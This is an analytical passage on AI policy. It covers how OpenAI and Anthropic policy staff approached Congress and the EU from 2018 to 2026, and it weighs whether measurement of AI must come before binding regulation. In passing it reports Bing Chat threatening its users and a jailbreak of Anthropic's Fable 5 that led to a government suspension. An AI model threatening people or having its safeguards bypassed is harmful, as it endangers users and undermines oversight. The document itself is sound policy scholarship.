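People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have a different complaint, that laboratory staff who shared this fear did not tell legislators about it plainly. Their main example comes from May 2024, well after the years in question. At the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington event on technology and national security, Senator Cory Booker asked Clark an open question about his priorities. One critic later complained to an Anthropic employee in an online forum that Clark had named the government's successful use of AI as his top priority and had not mentioned misalignment, the danger that a powerful system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. The critic concluded that Clark either did not care much about this danger or was not being open with policymakers, and held the policy team to a higher standard than other employees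 because Anthropic paid it to talk to governments.

This is a serious objection to a strategy for informing governments. Policy staff wanted to narrow the gap between what companies and officials knew, and one of the things only insiders knew was how worried they were. A senator can find a graph of compute in a newsletter, but is unlikely to learn a co-founder's private estimate of the chance of disaster unless the co-founder volunteers it.

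There are possible explanations besides the critic's two. Clark may have feared misalignment but judged that Booker could do more about other problems. He also thought that safety arguments failed with policymakers when they left out international competition, and he may have chosen his emphasis accordingly. At the forum he did say that very powerful systems needed tests before release, to keep products off the market if they could help a non-state group do serious harm. For other risks he thought that existing laws and testing procedures would mostly be enough, and he called America's failure to use AI the greatest risk.

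The record from the earlier years is mixed. Clark attached OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, to his 2018 testimony. The Charter is about "artificial general intelligence", meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building such a system first. Congress therefore had the warning in writing, but it was in an appendix, and none of Clark's recommendations dealt with such a race. In the body of the testimony he wrote about accidents, biased systems, fake videos and hostile uses of AI. When he answered senators' questions in September 2022, he talked about fairness, cyberattacks and computing for universities, and did not mention the possibility of humans losing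 control of AI.

### What the staff asked Congress for

The staff's requests to Congress are public. Clark made the first set in April 2018 and added others in his June 2019 testimony. He was at Anthropic by September 2022, when he testified to the Senate. Anthropic addressed *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) to the committees that set agency budgets.

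| Date and audience | What the staff asked for | Would it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018, House oversight subcommittee | Talks on ethical norms; more PhD fellowships and retraining; government competitions; a lead agency for measuring AI, perhaps NIST; perhaps a revived Office of Technology Assessment | No |
| June 2019, House science committee | A public forecasting service for AI; a suite of tests for bias; more openness about the AI that public bodies buy; research funding | Only if it sold to government and the buyer made openness a condition |
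| September 2022, Senate commerce committee | Full funding for the CHIPS and Science Act, a new law on chips and research; testbeds (shared facilities for trying out AI systems); the National AI Research Resource, a public computing service for academics; better testing tools from NIST | No |
| April 2023, House and Senate appropriators | $15 million more for NIST's AI work, and 22 more posts | No, since developers could choose whether to use the proposed testbed |

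Critics are right that on these four occasions the staff did not ask for a general duty on developers, but the staff also did not ask Congress to reject one.

The 2018 testimony contains the clearest statement that something else could take the place of law, but Clark was talking about ethical norms, not measurement. He wanted researchers, companies and officials to agree on how to develop AI responsibly. He said regulation would then be much easier to apply, because the norms could become "templates for law". A few paragraphs later, he praised research on bias for creating checks on AI development "without the need for hard laws", and said early work on norms would help avoid "reactive regulation". The two passages are compatible if he wanted a few well-prepared laws. But a congressman who disliked regulation could reasonably have concluded from the testimony that legislation could wait.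 Ochigame's criticism of voluntary ethics applies better to this part of the testimony than to anything Clark said about NIST.

By 2022 Clark was asking for something more like product safety testing. He described an "assurance ecosystem" in which shared tests would show users and officials whether a system was reliable, and compared it to the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs. He wanted the government to support testing both before and after release, but he did not ask for a legal requirement that systems pass the tests. American carmakers, by contrast, have to meet federal safety standards, and drug companies have to prove that a medicine works before selling it.

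Clark also relied heavily on rivalry with China. He told the Senate that the United States and China were at roughly the same point in AI development, and that Huawei had published the first replication of GPT-3 less than a year after OpenAI described the original. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found that the national interest is among the most common justifications for industry influence over regulation, along with complaints about red tape and claims that regulation stifles innovation. Clark's argument fits this pattern only partly, because he was requesting public spending, not opposing a rule.

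Anthropic's 2023 memo has the most precise numbers. NIST had last received all the AI money and staff it requested in the 2020 budget, which added 12 posts at the start of 2021. Staffing levelled off at the beginning of 2022, and funding did not grow between the 2022 and 2023 budgets. For 2024, NIST had asked for $5 million more and an estimated 11 posts. Anthropic's proposed increase included that request and added another $10 million and 11 posts. Anthropic said the full increase would double the number of NIST staff working on AI. NIST could use the money to check whether existing tests were scientifically valid, design new ones, write standards for what developers should disclose, and run a testbed for language models.

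Anthropic described this investment as "ambitious" in the memo's title, but NIST itself had requested a $25 million increase for AI in its 2021 budget. Clark had told the Senate seven months before the memo that a leading model cost millions to tens of millions of dollars to train, so Anthropic was asking the government to spend roughly as much on extra measurement as a company might spend on one training run.

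*An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the Anthropic post that accompanied the memo, is the best evidence that measurement competed with regulation. Anthropic mentioned calls for new federal agencies, laws in several countries that would impose compliance requirements, and a pause in AI development. It granted that these ideas had merit, then offered "a simpler, 'shovel ready' idea", more money for NIST, which it said received comparatively little attention. An appropriator would see a cheap, finished proposal next to several difficult ones. Anthropic also wrote that measurement was no cure-all and would complement audits and legislation. But it called measurement a "prerequisite to effective regulation", which suggests that rules would come later.

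### What senators asked

Staff choose what to put in written testimony but have less control over what they are asked. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024), the record of the Senate Commerce Committee's September 2022 hearing, includes the full discussion, in which no senator asked Clark whether companies like Anthropic should need a licence or have to test their models. Senators mainly wanted to know how to spend the money from the CHIPS and Science Act, which the President had signed the month before. Clark was one of six witnesses, and the others spoke about quantum computing, blockchain and supercomputers.

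Senator Amy Klobuchar came closest. She described a bill she was sponsoring with Senators Chris Coons and Rob Portman that would require digital platforms to give independent researchers access to data, and asked what a researcher would need to judge an AI system's effects on users. Clark answered that researchers needed access to the system itself and the ability to test it. He added that companies should not have sole control of this access, and that researchers should be able to continue even if they found "uncomfortable things". This went well beyond the 2021 paper, in which he and Whittlestone wanted governments to see only what an ordinary customer could see. But Klobuchar was asking about social media, and Clark did not endorse the bill by name or suggest a similar duty for developers of language models.

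Klobuchar then asked how the National AI Research Resource would help. Clark compared modern AI systems to Swiss Army knives whose tools nobody fully knows without long testing. With public computing, he said, researchers could build systems comparable to the industry's opaque ones, test what those systems could do, and work out which capabilities needed regulation and which were simply exciting. He was open to regulation here, but saw it as a result of research.

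Clark's answer to Senator Gary Peters was a missed opportunity. Peters asked what was preventing better testing of AI, with self-driving cars as his example, and what resources would help. Clark said that researchers needed detailed simulations of cities, people and weather, and the computing power to run them. Yet in 2018 he had complained to the House about the secrecy of self-driving car companies. A law requiring companies to report their performance figures would solve that problem, but more computing power would not. Peters's question about resources partly explains the answer, but he had also asked about obstacles, and Clark did not mention secrecy.

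### The binding proposals were in papers

Clark did propose a binding system, but in an academic paper. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), he and Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto scholar also affiliated with OpenAI, argued that governments were too slow and too short of money to regulate AI by themselves, and that self-regulation lacked political accountability. They proposed a market in regulation instead, using commercial drones as an example.

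Small, deliberate changes to what a drone's vision system sees can make it mistake one object for another. Under the scheme, a government would first decide how well drones must resist such attacks, for example by limiting how many may succeed. It would license several private regulators that could show they achieved this result, and a law would require drone companies to buy the services of one of them. The private regulator might test each client's system against a secret set of attacks and require changes before the drones could fly. The government would audit the regulators, and could cap each one's market share and make it easy for clients to switch. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's target, but could not lower it.

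If a government applied this scheme to AI in general, OpenAI would have to pay for its own supervision, so Clark and Hadfield cannot have thought measurement or voluntary norms were enough. They also gave reasons to be cautious about private oversight, including the credit-rating agencies' part in the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In Britain, where several bodies regulate lawyers, they found little real competition between regulators, partly because a solicitor cannot easily become a barrister.

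A critic could still object to two parts of the design. A law creating a regulatory market would probably have to override other rules for the same companies, so a weak one could leave the public with less protection than before. Clark and Hadfield also suggested that an industry consortium might start the scheme voluntarily and might authorise units inside its member companies to act as regulators, under rules meant to keep them independent. They expected the consortium to hand over to a public agency eventually, but without a deadline the voluntary stage could become permanent.

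Brundage's largest project of the period was closer to the measurement work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) recommended ways for developers to prove their claims about their systems. Its 59 authors included Clark, Hadfield and four people affiliated with the Partnership on AI, which Ochigame had accused of watering down criticism. The report started from the weakness Ochigame had attacked, that ethics principles are voluntary and outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows them.

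"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" made ten recommendations, none of which called for a legislature to impose a new duty. Most were for developers, such as inviting attacks on their own systems, paying people who find flaws, and sharing information about accidents. The paper recommended that standards bodies develop requirements for audit trails, the records that let an investigator reconstruct what a safety-critical system did. The main role it gave governments was to provide funding, above all for academic computing power. For outside audits, it recommended only that a coalition create a task force to research how to run and pay for them.

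But they wrote that private audits should complement government regulation, that existing rules were insufficient, and that the enforcement of relevant laws "matters greatly". One form of auditing they described was an independent body with government backing to police and punish. They compared AI to aviation, where passengers trust aircraft because of laws and institutions as well as engineering. The report could have helped a legislator who already wanted to write a law, since it explained which claims an inspector could check and how.

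The same people wrote favourably about binding rules in papers but left them out of their requests to Congress. Clark did not mention regulatory markets in any of his three main recommendations to the Senate in 2022. In April 2023 Hadfield and Clark published a new version of the scheme, in which private regulators could lose their licences for poor performance. That month Anthropic asked Congress for more money for NIST. Hadfield and Clark wrote that governments would need the technical expertise to judge private regulators' results, which NIST could have helped to supply. Yet Anthropic did not tell appropriators in its memo or its post that the money could prepare the way for a compulsory scheme.

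### OpenAI in Brussels

The European case is a better test of what a company wanted, because officials there were already writing binding rules. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained European Commission documents through freedom of information requests and published them in Time. Three OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An official with direct knowledge of the contacts told Perrigo that the staff did not say what good regulation would look like. Officials came away thinking OpenAI feared that overregulation might harm innovation, which is one of the common arguments Birhane and colleagues identified.

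In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that people could use GPT-3's abilities in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check, and the freedom to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment. It also described its own safety measures, which it called "industry-leading", and appeared to suggest that these measures should keep its systems out of the high-risk class.

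Some of this was reasonable. The Act defined risk mostly by use, and a program that drafts job adverts does not decide whom to hire. A rule that delayed an urgent safety fix would also have defeated its purpose. The general argument is harder to defend. If only the company that uses a model for a risky purpose has legal duties, those duties fall on a firm that did not build the model and may know little about it. Earlier in 2022, the experiment on criminal defendants by Ganguli and colleagues had shown that a model can have uses nobody designed it for. If a developer cannot list its model's abilities in advance, its customers are unlikely to be able to.

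The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment that OpenAI opposed, and gave developers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties than high-risk systems had. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, said that the company boasted about its safety practices but said no when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, that it had drawn on that experience in commenting on the draft, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Perrigo also reported that Microsoft and Google had argued for lighter duties on the developers of general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's influence on the result is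 uncertain.

American lobbying registers would not have revealed any of this, because they do not cover meetings in Brussels and OpenAI had still not registered in Washington a year after its first meeting with the European Commission. The lack of registrations shows only that the company had not yet hired many people to press Congress on particular bills. It is weak evidence that the company was neutral about regulation.

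### Whether measurement was the reason

The Brussels episode is strong evidence that OpenAI resisted some binding rules in 2022, but it provides little evidence that measurement was the reason. In the parts of the white paper that Perrigo describes, OpenAI based its case on its own safety practices and did not argue that Europe should measure AI before regulating it. Microsoft and Google took a similar position on who should bear the regulatory burden, and commercial interest is enough to explain all three companies' views.

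Clark's and Whittlestone's records also count against the claim. Clark did more than anyone else to promote measurement, and he also co-wrote the most binding proposal. Whittlestone, his co-author in 2021, had publicly welcomed the draft AI Act as a historic opportunity a few months before their paper appeared. If working on measurement made people lose interest in law, the effect should have been clearest in these two.

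Measurement may still have taken time and attention from regulation. Clark spent much of his time making graphs, and a small policy team that answers hundreds of officials cannot also draft many bills. Measurement also gave the staff a constructive answer whenever a politician asked what to do, which let them avoid a harder one without seeming evasive. The exchange with Peters fits this pattern, and so does Anthropic's "shovel ready" post. But a team that wanted to avoid discussing regulation could have talked about skills or research funding instead, as Clark also did at length in 2018. Whether out of prudence or convenience, the staff would have left binding rules out of their testimony even without graphs of compute.

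The best evidence that measurement took the place of arguing for regulation would be internal documents showing that staff had prepared a request for binding rules and then replaced it with one about measurement. Without such documents, it seems most likely that the same caution led staff both to emphasize measurement and to say nothing about duties.

### Whether law would have come sooner

This claim has the least support, at least for the United States. Klobuchar's bill had sponsors from both parties and would have applied to companies that the public already distrusted, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. A request for regulation from a small laboratory that few voters had heard of would have been less likely to succeed, especially before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject in late 2022.

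In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems and take licences away from developers that broke safety standards. He was by then one of the best-known people in technology, and he asked for far more than Clark ever had. Two years later Congress had not created the agency. This is only a rough test of what arguing for regulation could achieve, because Altman's testimony was not part of a sustained campaign, and Perrigo's report the following month gave senators a reason to doubt how much regulation OpenAI really wanted.

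The critics' case is stronger for Europe. Officials there had the power to regulate and intended to, so a laboratory that argued for strict duties on general-purpose models in 2022 could have changed the text of the AI Act, especially if it had contradicted Microsoft and Google. This would probably have made the law stronger but not earlier, since the Commission had already proposed it in April 2021.

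It is easier to defend a more modest version of the critics' claim, which is that the years of quiet work could have left Congress better prepared for when it became interested. By March 2023 many more officials were approaching Anthropic's policy team than a few months earlier. But the binding scheme that Clark had worked out in detail was about drones, and the detailed proposal that Anthropic gave Congress that April was about NIST's budget. If staff had spent some of the previous five years drafting a short bill requiring large developers to report their training runs and test results, they could have given it to Congress then. Congress might well have ignored it, but members who wanted to act would have had a text to debate.

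## Whether rules have to wait for measurement

If governments have to be able to measure a technology before they can regulate it, a bill requiring developers to report their training runs would have been premature in 2023. Anthropic took roughly this view of measurement in the April 2023 post that accompanied its NIST budget request. The post called measurement "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation". Clark had been blunter in his August 2022 thread. He wrote that most policymakers assumed somebody could accurately evaluate whether a system was fair, when nobody could, and that governments were writing regulations that no existing technology could enforce.

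### The steps of the argument

Suppose a law says that a hiring program must be fair. The case for measuring first runs like this:

1. The law draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.
2. An inspector needs a test to tell which side of the line a program is on.
3. For many of the qualities lawmakers care about in AI, researchers have not agreed on a test.
4. Without one, officials ignore the law, enforce it arbitrarily or let companies pick a test they will pass.
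5. Governments should therefore develop the tests before they write the law.

The first four steps are sound, and they show that measurement helps governments enforce rules. The fifth, that no rule should come before a measure, follows only if every useful rule sets this sort of threshold, and many do not. An official can check whether a company registered a model, reported an accident or let an inspector in without being able to score the model. A city that bans a use of AI has to define that use, but it does not need to measure a system's error rate. Anthropic explained its word "prerequisite" by saying that measurement tools can ensure that systems meet "appropriate safety thresholds", and it was right about rules that set such thresholds.

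Clark's own example, fairness, shows a different limit. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a court scoring system, wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both sides had measured something real. Mathematicians then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both tests. More measurement cannot settle which test belongs in law, so in such cases lawmakers have to choose a test before anyone knows what to measure.

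### What happens when the test is missing or slow

Two episodes in 2026 support the modest claim. OpenAI proposed that developers of the most advanced models be required to have them evaluated before release by CAISI, the AI testing centre inside NIST. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this proposal, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Whether models were actually tested before release would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to finish on time. If five laboratories each submitted a model and CAISI finished only three evaluations by the deadline, the other two models could legally be released without a completed evaluation.

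In the other episode, the government acted without an agreed measure. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The government cited a jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported that by late June the two sides were discussing a common technical framework for evaluating future jailbreaks, while the models remained offline.

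Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but with no agreed scale of severity, nobody could show whether it was right. This is the arbitrary enforcement predicted in the fourth step. The restriction still took effect, and work on a shared measure began in earnest only once a company had models offline. The lack of a measure made the rule worse but did not prevent it, and the rule gave both sides a reason to develop a measure.

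### The case for regulating to get evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a shortage of evidence is a reason to pass some laws sooner. They wrote in February 2025, a few months after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". They accept that evidence is indispensable, but object that the evidence officials already have is not a fair sample of the risks.

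Part of the problem is what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure. They can readily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but it may still make subtler associations that are much harder to detect. Even tests that look relevant can mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability. New kinds of disaster also leave no record in advance. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the one that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

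This criticism applies to the policy staff's own work, since OpenAI chose to measure compute because it was easy to count. An agency that did more of the same measuring would have learned more about the same subjects.

The proposed remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that a lack of information can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. If a law makes developers register models above a certain cost and lawmakers set the threshold badly, some companies fill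 in unnecessary forms. Without the law, officials may not know that the models exist.

The paper also explains why companies will not volunteer the information. Lawyers commonly warn engineers against writing down dangers, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later show the email to a jury. A company is therefore safer in court if it never writes a risk down. The paper proposes reversing this incentive by making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare one developer's records with those of its rivals, so that a careless developer would look worse than a candid one. As part of its case against waiting, the paper cites Hadfield and Clark's work on regulatory markets, Clark's most binding proposal, for the idea that such a system could start a race towards better practice.

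The paper is less convincing about the quality of the reports developers would write. A duty to assess a risk yields little if nobody knows how to assess it, and a company can file a long report on the wrong tests. The paper answers the objection that its proposals are burdensome by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding of them. But a law that requires what companies already do mainly adds evidence about their less careful competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows American state bills up to June 2026, finds that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the strictest gained little support.

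### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the call for more research

Casper and colleagues compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with earlier campaigns against regulation. They print three quotations without attribution and ask the reader to guess the sources, which are a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who thought the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The paper also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

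The guessing game is effective but proves less than it seems to, since people who honestly lack evidence use the same words as people who are stalling. The 1965 case is damning because the US Surgeon General had already concluded the year before that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 2022 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe, though there was such evidence of bias in face recognition.

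Clark's calls for public measurement also differed from calls to wait. He wanted the government to spend money and hire people immediately, and to run the tests itself rather than leave them to industry. Someone who only wanted delay would have had little reason to ask for more staff at NIST.

Anthropic's request for more NIST funding still resembles a tobacco executive's request for more studies, because neither the company nor the executive said which finding would be enough to justify a law. Someone who wants evidence to act on can be expected to name such a finding, or at least to support requiring companies to hand over what they know. The policy staff did neither in their requests to Congress between 2018 and April 2023. That does not make them merchants of doubt, but a legislator who wanted to wait could quote the word "prerequisite" in support.

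The two camps agreed in part. The paper lists fifteen measures for governments to take, and the first is a public institute to research risks and evaluate systems, much as Clark had wanted. According to the paper, as of February 2025 Britain and the United States each had an institute, but neither had enacted any of the other fourteen measures.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is the best-documented case of AI being both measured and regulated. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru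 needed no law or special access to do this, which also counts in favour of Whittlestone and Clark's "standard customer" argument.

Within about a year, the three vendors released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. But a follow-up study in 2019 found that Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not tested, misclassified about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Publicity had improved the products that researchers named much more than the rest of the market.

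In December 2019 NIST published a far larger test, of 189 programs from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. It tested how well the programs could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Many programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces between 10 and 100 times as often as white ones, while some of the most accurate showed only small differences. Developers submitted their programs voluntarily, and Amazon had not submitted the one it sold to police.

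The strictest rules came before NIST's test. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, seven months before the test came out, and Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville followed that year. Councillors knew about *Gender Shades*, but they also objected to surveillance even if it was accurate. In March 2020, Washington state instead passed the kind of law Microsoft had lobbied for. It required vendors that supplied state and local agencies to let outsiders test their services for unfair differences between groups, and to plan a remedy if the tests found any. This was process regulation as Casper and colleagues describe it, and it applied to vendors who might never have volunteered for NIST's test.

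Congress had better government measurements of facial recognition than of any other AI technology, but it passed no general law. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon suspended sales to police, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police forces until there was a federal law. The companies were responding to the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. NIST had published nothing that month to prompt them, though years of published error rates had given the protesters specific evidence to cite.

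In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission used its general power over unfair business practices to accuse the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It complained, among other things, that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, or even asked about it, before using it. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. The commission did not have to set an acceptable error rate, because it treated the failure to check accuracy as a fault in itself.

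### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act is the best recent evidence for the prerequisite argument. The Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators left the detail to technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law.

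The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date by a wide margin. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and guidance were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. As of late 2026, the duties are still not in force. They are due to start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

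The Commission's stated reason for the postponement was that the standards were late. The delay would have been hard to justify otherwise, but late standards were probably not the only cause. The standards are optional, so companies may show compliance in other ways, and the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when the standards bodies are late. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause, when the Commission was already cutting regulation to make Europe more competitive. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 without a finished standard. Developers could instead rely on a code of practice that independent experts had drafted in under a year.

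The postponement is also awkward for Casper and colleagues, because most of the delayed duties are process rules. A rule such as "manage your risks appropriately" is easy to write into a statute, but it is hard to comply with or inspect until somebody specifies what it requires. But the committee writing those details began work in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, and it would have had much less reason to start without the prospect of a law.

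### Cars

American car safety shows how duties and tests can develop together. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the government to issue its first standards by the end of January 1967, based on existing ones. Officials borrowed from engineering societies and from the government's rules for the cars it bought. From 1968 new cars had to have seat belts, which an inspector could check for by looking. The Act also required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects, a process duty that gave regulators information they had lacked.

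The regulators next wanted cars to protect people who did not buckle up, with devices such as airbags. Testing this required crashing a car with a dummy inside, and two cars might get different results if the dummies differed. Carmakers sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not specified the dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective, as the Act required. Here the rule did have to wait for the measure, but only for months. The agency adopted a detailed specification in 1973, using a dummy that General Motors had developed. The political fight delayed the requirement much longer, by well over a decade. One administration cancelled it, the Supreme Court ruled the cancellation unlawful, and most buyers did not get airbags or automatic belts until around 1990.

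The industry also shows why public tests cannot replace disclosure. Ford had found in its own crash tests that the fuel system of the Pinto, a small car it launched in 1970, could fail in a rear collision at about 20 miles an hour. It sold the car anyway, and the people at risk did not have the test results. Burn victims learned of the tests through the courts, in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Casper and colleagues cite as a case that a company lost partly because of its own records.

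The argument that rules must wait for measurement is in one respect stronger for AI than for cars, because engineers in 1967 knew what a crash did to a human body, while an AI lab in 2022 could not list what its model could do. Regulators probably could not have written a crash test for language models that year, but they could have required companies to give notice of defects.

### Amodei's sequence and the objection to it

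By 2026 the argument had moved from whether to measure AI before regulating it to how long to wait between the two. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* proposed starting with laws that make developers disclose their tests and safety practices. Legislators could then write narrower and tougher rules as "more specific and actionable evidence" of danger emerged. Amodei feared that prescriptive laws passed too early would impose tests that wasted time without improving safety ("safety theater"), and that the backlash would discredit later attempts. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had similarly argued for flexible minimum standards because safety practices "remain in their early stages". Frazier (2026), writing in Lawfare, thought that applying Amodei's principles might give the states and Congress a more evidence-driven approach.

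This sequence already departs from Anthropic's 2023 position. Evidence still comes before strict rules, but producing it is now a legal duty, which is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted.

*Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in Transformer by its editor, Shakeel Hashim, objects that binding rules could come too late. Hashim noted that Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California did not pass its transparency law until September 2025, 34 months later. If binding rules took as long from the date of Amodei's essay, they would arrive in late 2028, after the dangers he was describing. Hashim also pointed out that Amodei sometimes defended starting with transparency as wise and sometimes as the only course that was politically possible. If it is wise, Anthropic should wait for the evidence, but if it is only what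 politics allows, Anthropic should try to change the politics, as Hashim wanted.

A defender could answer that strict bills kept failing, so pushing for them might have taken even longer. But the objection does not depend on a strict bill passing at once. Legislators can draft the binding stage during the disclosure stage and agree in advance what finding would bring it into force. Amodei names no such finding in his January essay.

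Amodei does not seem to have answered Hashim directly. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he defended transparency as right for 2023 and 2024 but said it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". His defence drew on Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, he wrote, items that mattered very little could take 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. He proposed compulsory testing for the most advanced models and a government power to block their release, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. He also conceded that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

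The change took under five months, which supports his claim to follow the evidence. But the evidence he stressed was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had found and announced itself. He did not mention anything officials had learned from the new transparency laws. He moved on to the second stage of the sequence when the first had barely begun to work.

That same month Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework that all but abandons the claim that rules must wait. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but asks for a law requiring large developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. As with crash dummies, the requirement would come first and the tests would improve while it was in force. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable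 models and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Government would set standards for evaluators, help to fund them and perhaps assign them to developers at random, so that companies could not pick a lenient one.

In September, Amodei (2026) kept the most persuasive part of the older argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing AI down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not deceive or act coherently enough to be worth studying, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a good reason not to have paused in 2023, but a poor reason not to have required reports, which would have imposed little burden and left officials with three years of records. By November, when ten of the months that Hashim had worried about had passed, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation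 based on five principles, including testing, evaluators placed inside companies and limits on the speed of progress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal legislation had largely stalled and that one academic expected President Trump to veto whatever the incoming Democratic Congress passed.

The main resistance to binding rules in 2026 came from fear of delay rather than a lack of measures. David Sacks, by then out of the White House, said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation is not the main reason the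 car industry is concentrated. Better tests would speed up approval, but they would not change Sacks's mind about whether to require it.

People who want rules still disagree about whether measurement has to come first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would start with voluntary reviews and might later make them compulsory, while Amodei wanted a power to block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that outsiders should test AI systems and use the tests "to develop standards to feed into policy". Clark had favoured putting tests before policy since 2018, but a month before he wrote this, his own company had asked for the legal duty first.

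## What governments built, and whether this work was the cause

In 2018, when Clark first asked Congress to measure AI progress, NIST tested particular products such as face recognition programs, but no government employed a team to test the most capable AI systems. Britain set one up in 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries. The policy staff had been asking for something like this for five years, but the new bodies appeared only after ChatGPT's release and do only part of what the 2021 paper proposed.

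### The testing bodies

The British, American and European bodies differ most in whether a developer can refuse them.

| Body | Money and staff | How it gets to see a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Developers agree to it |
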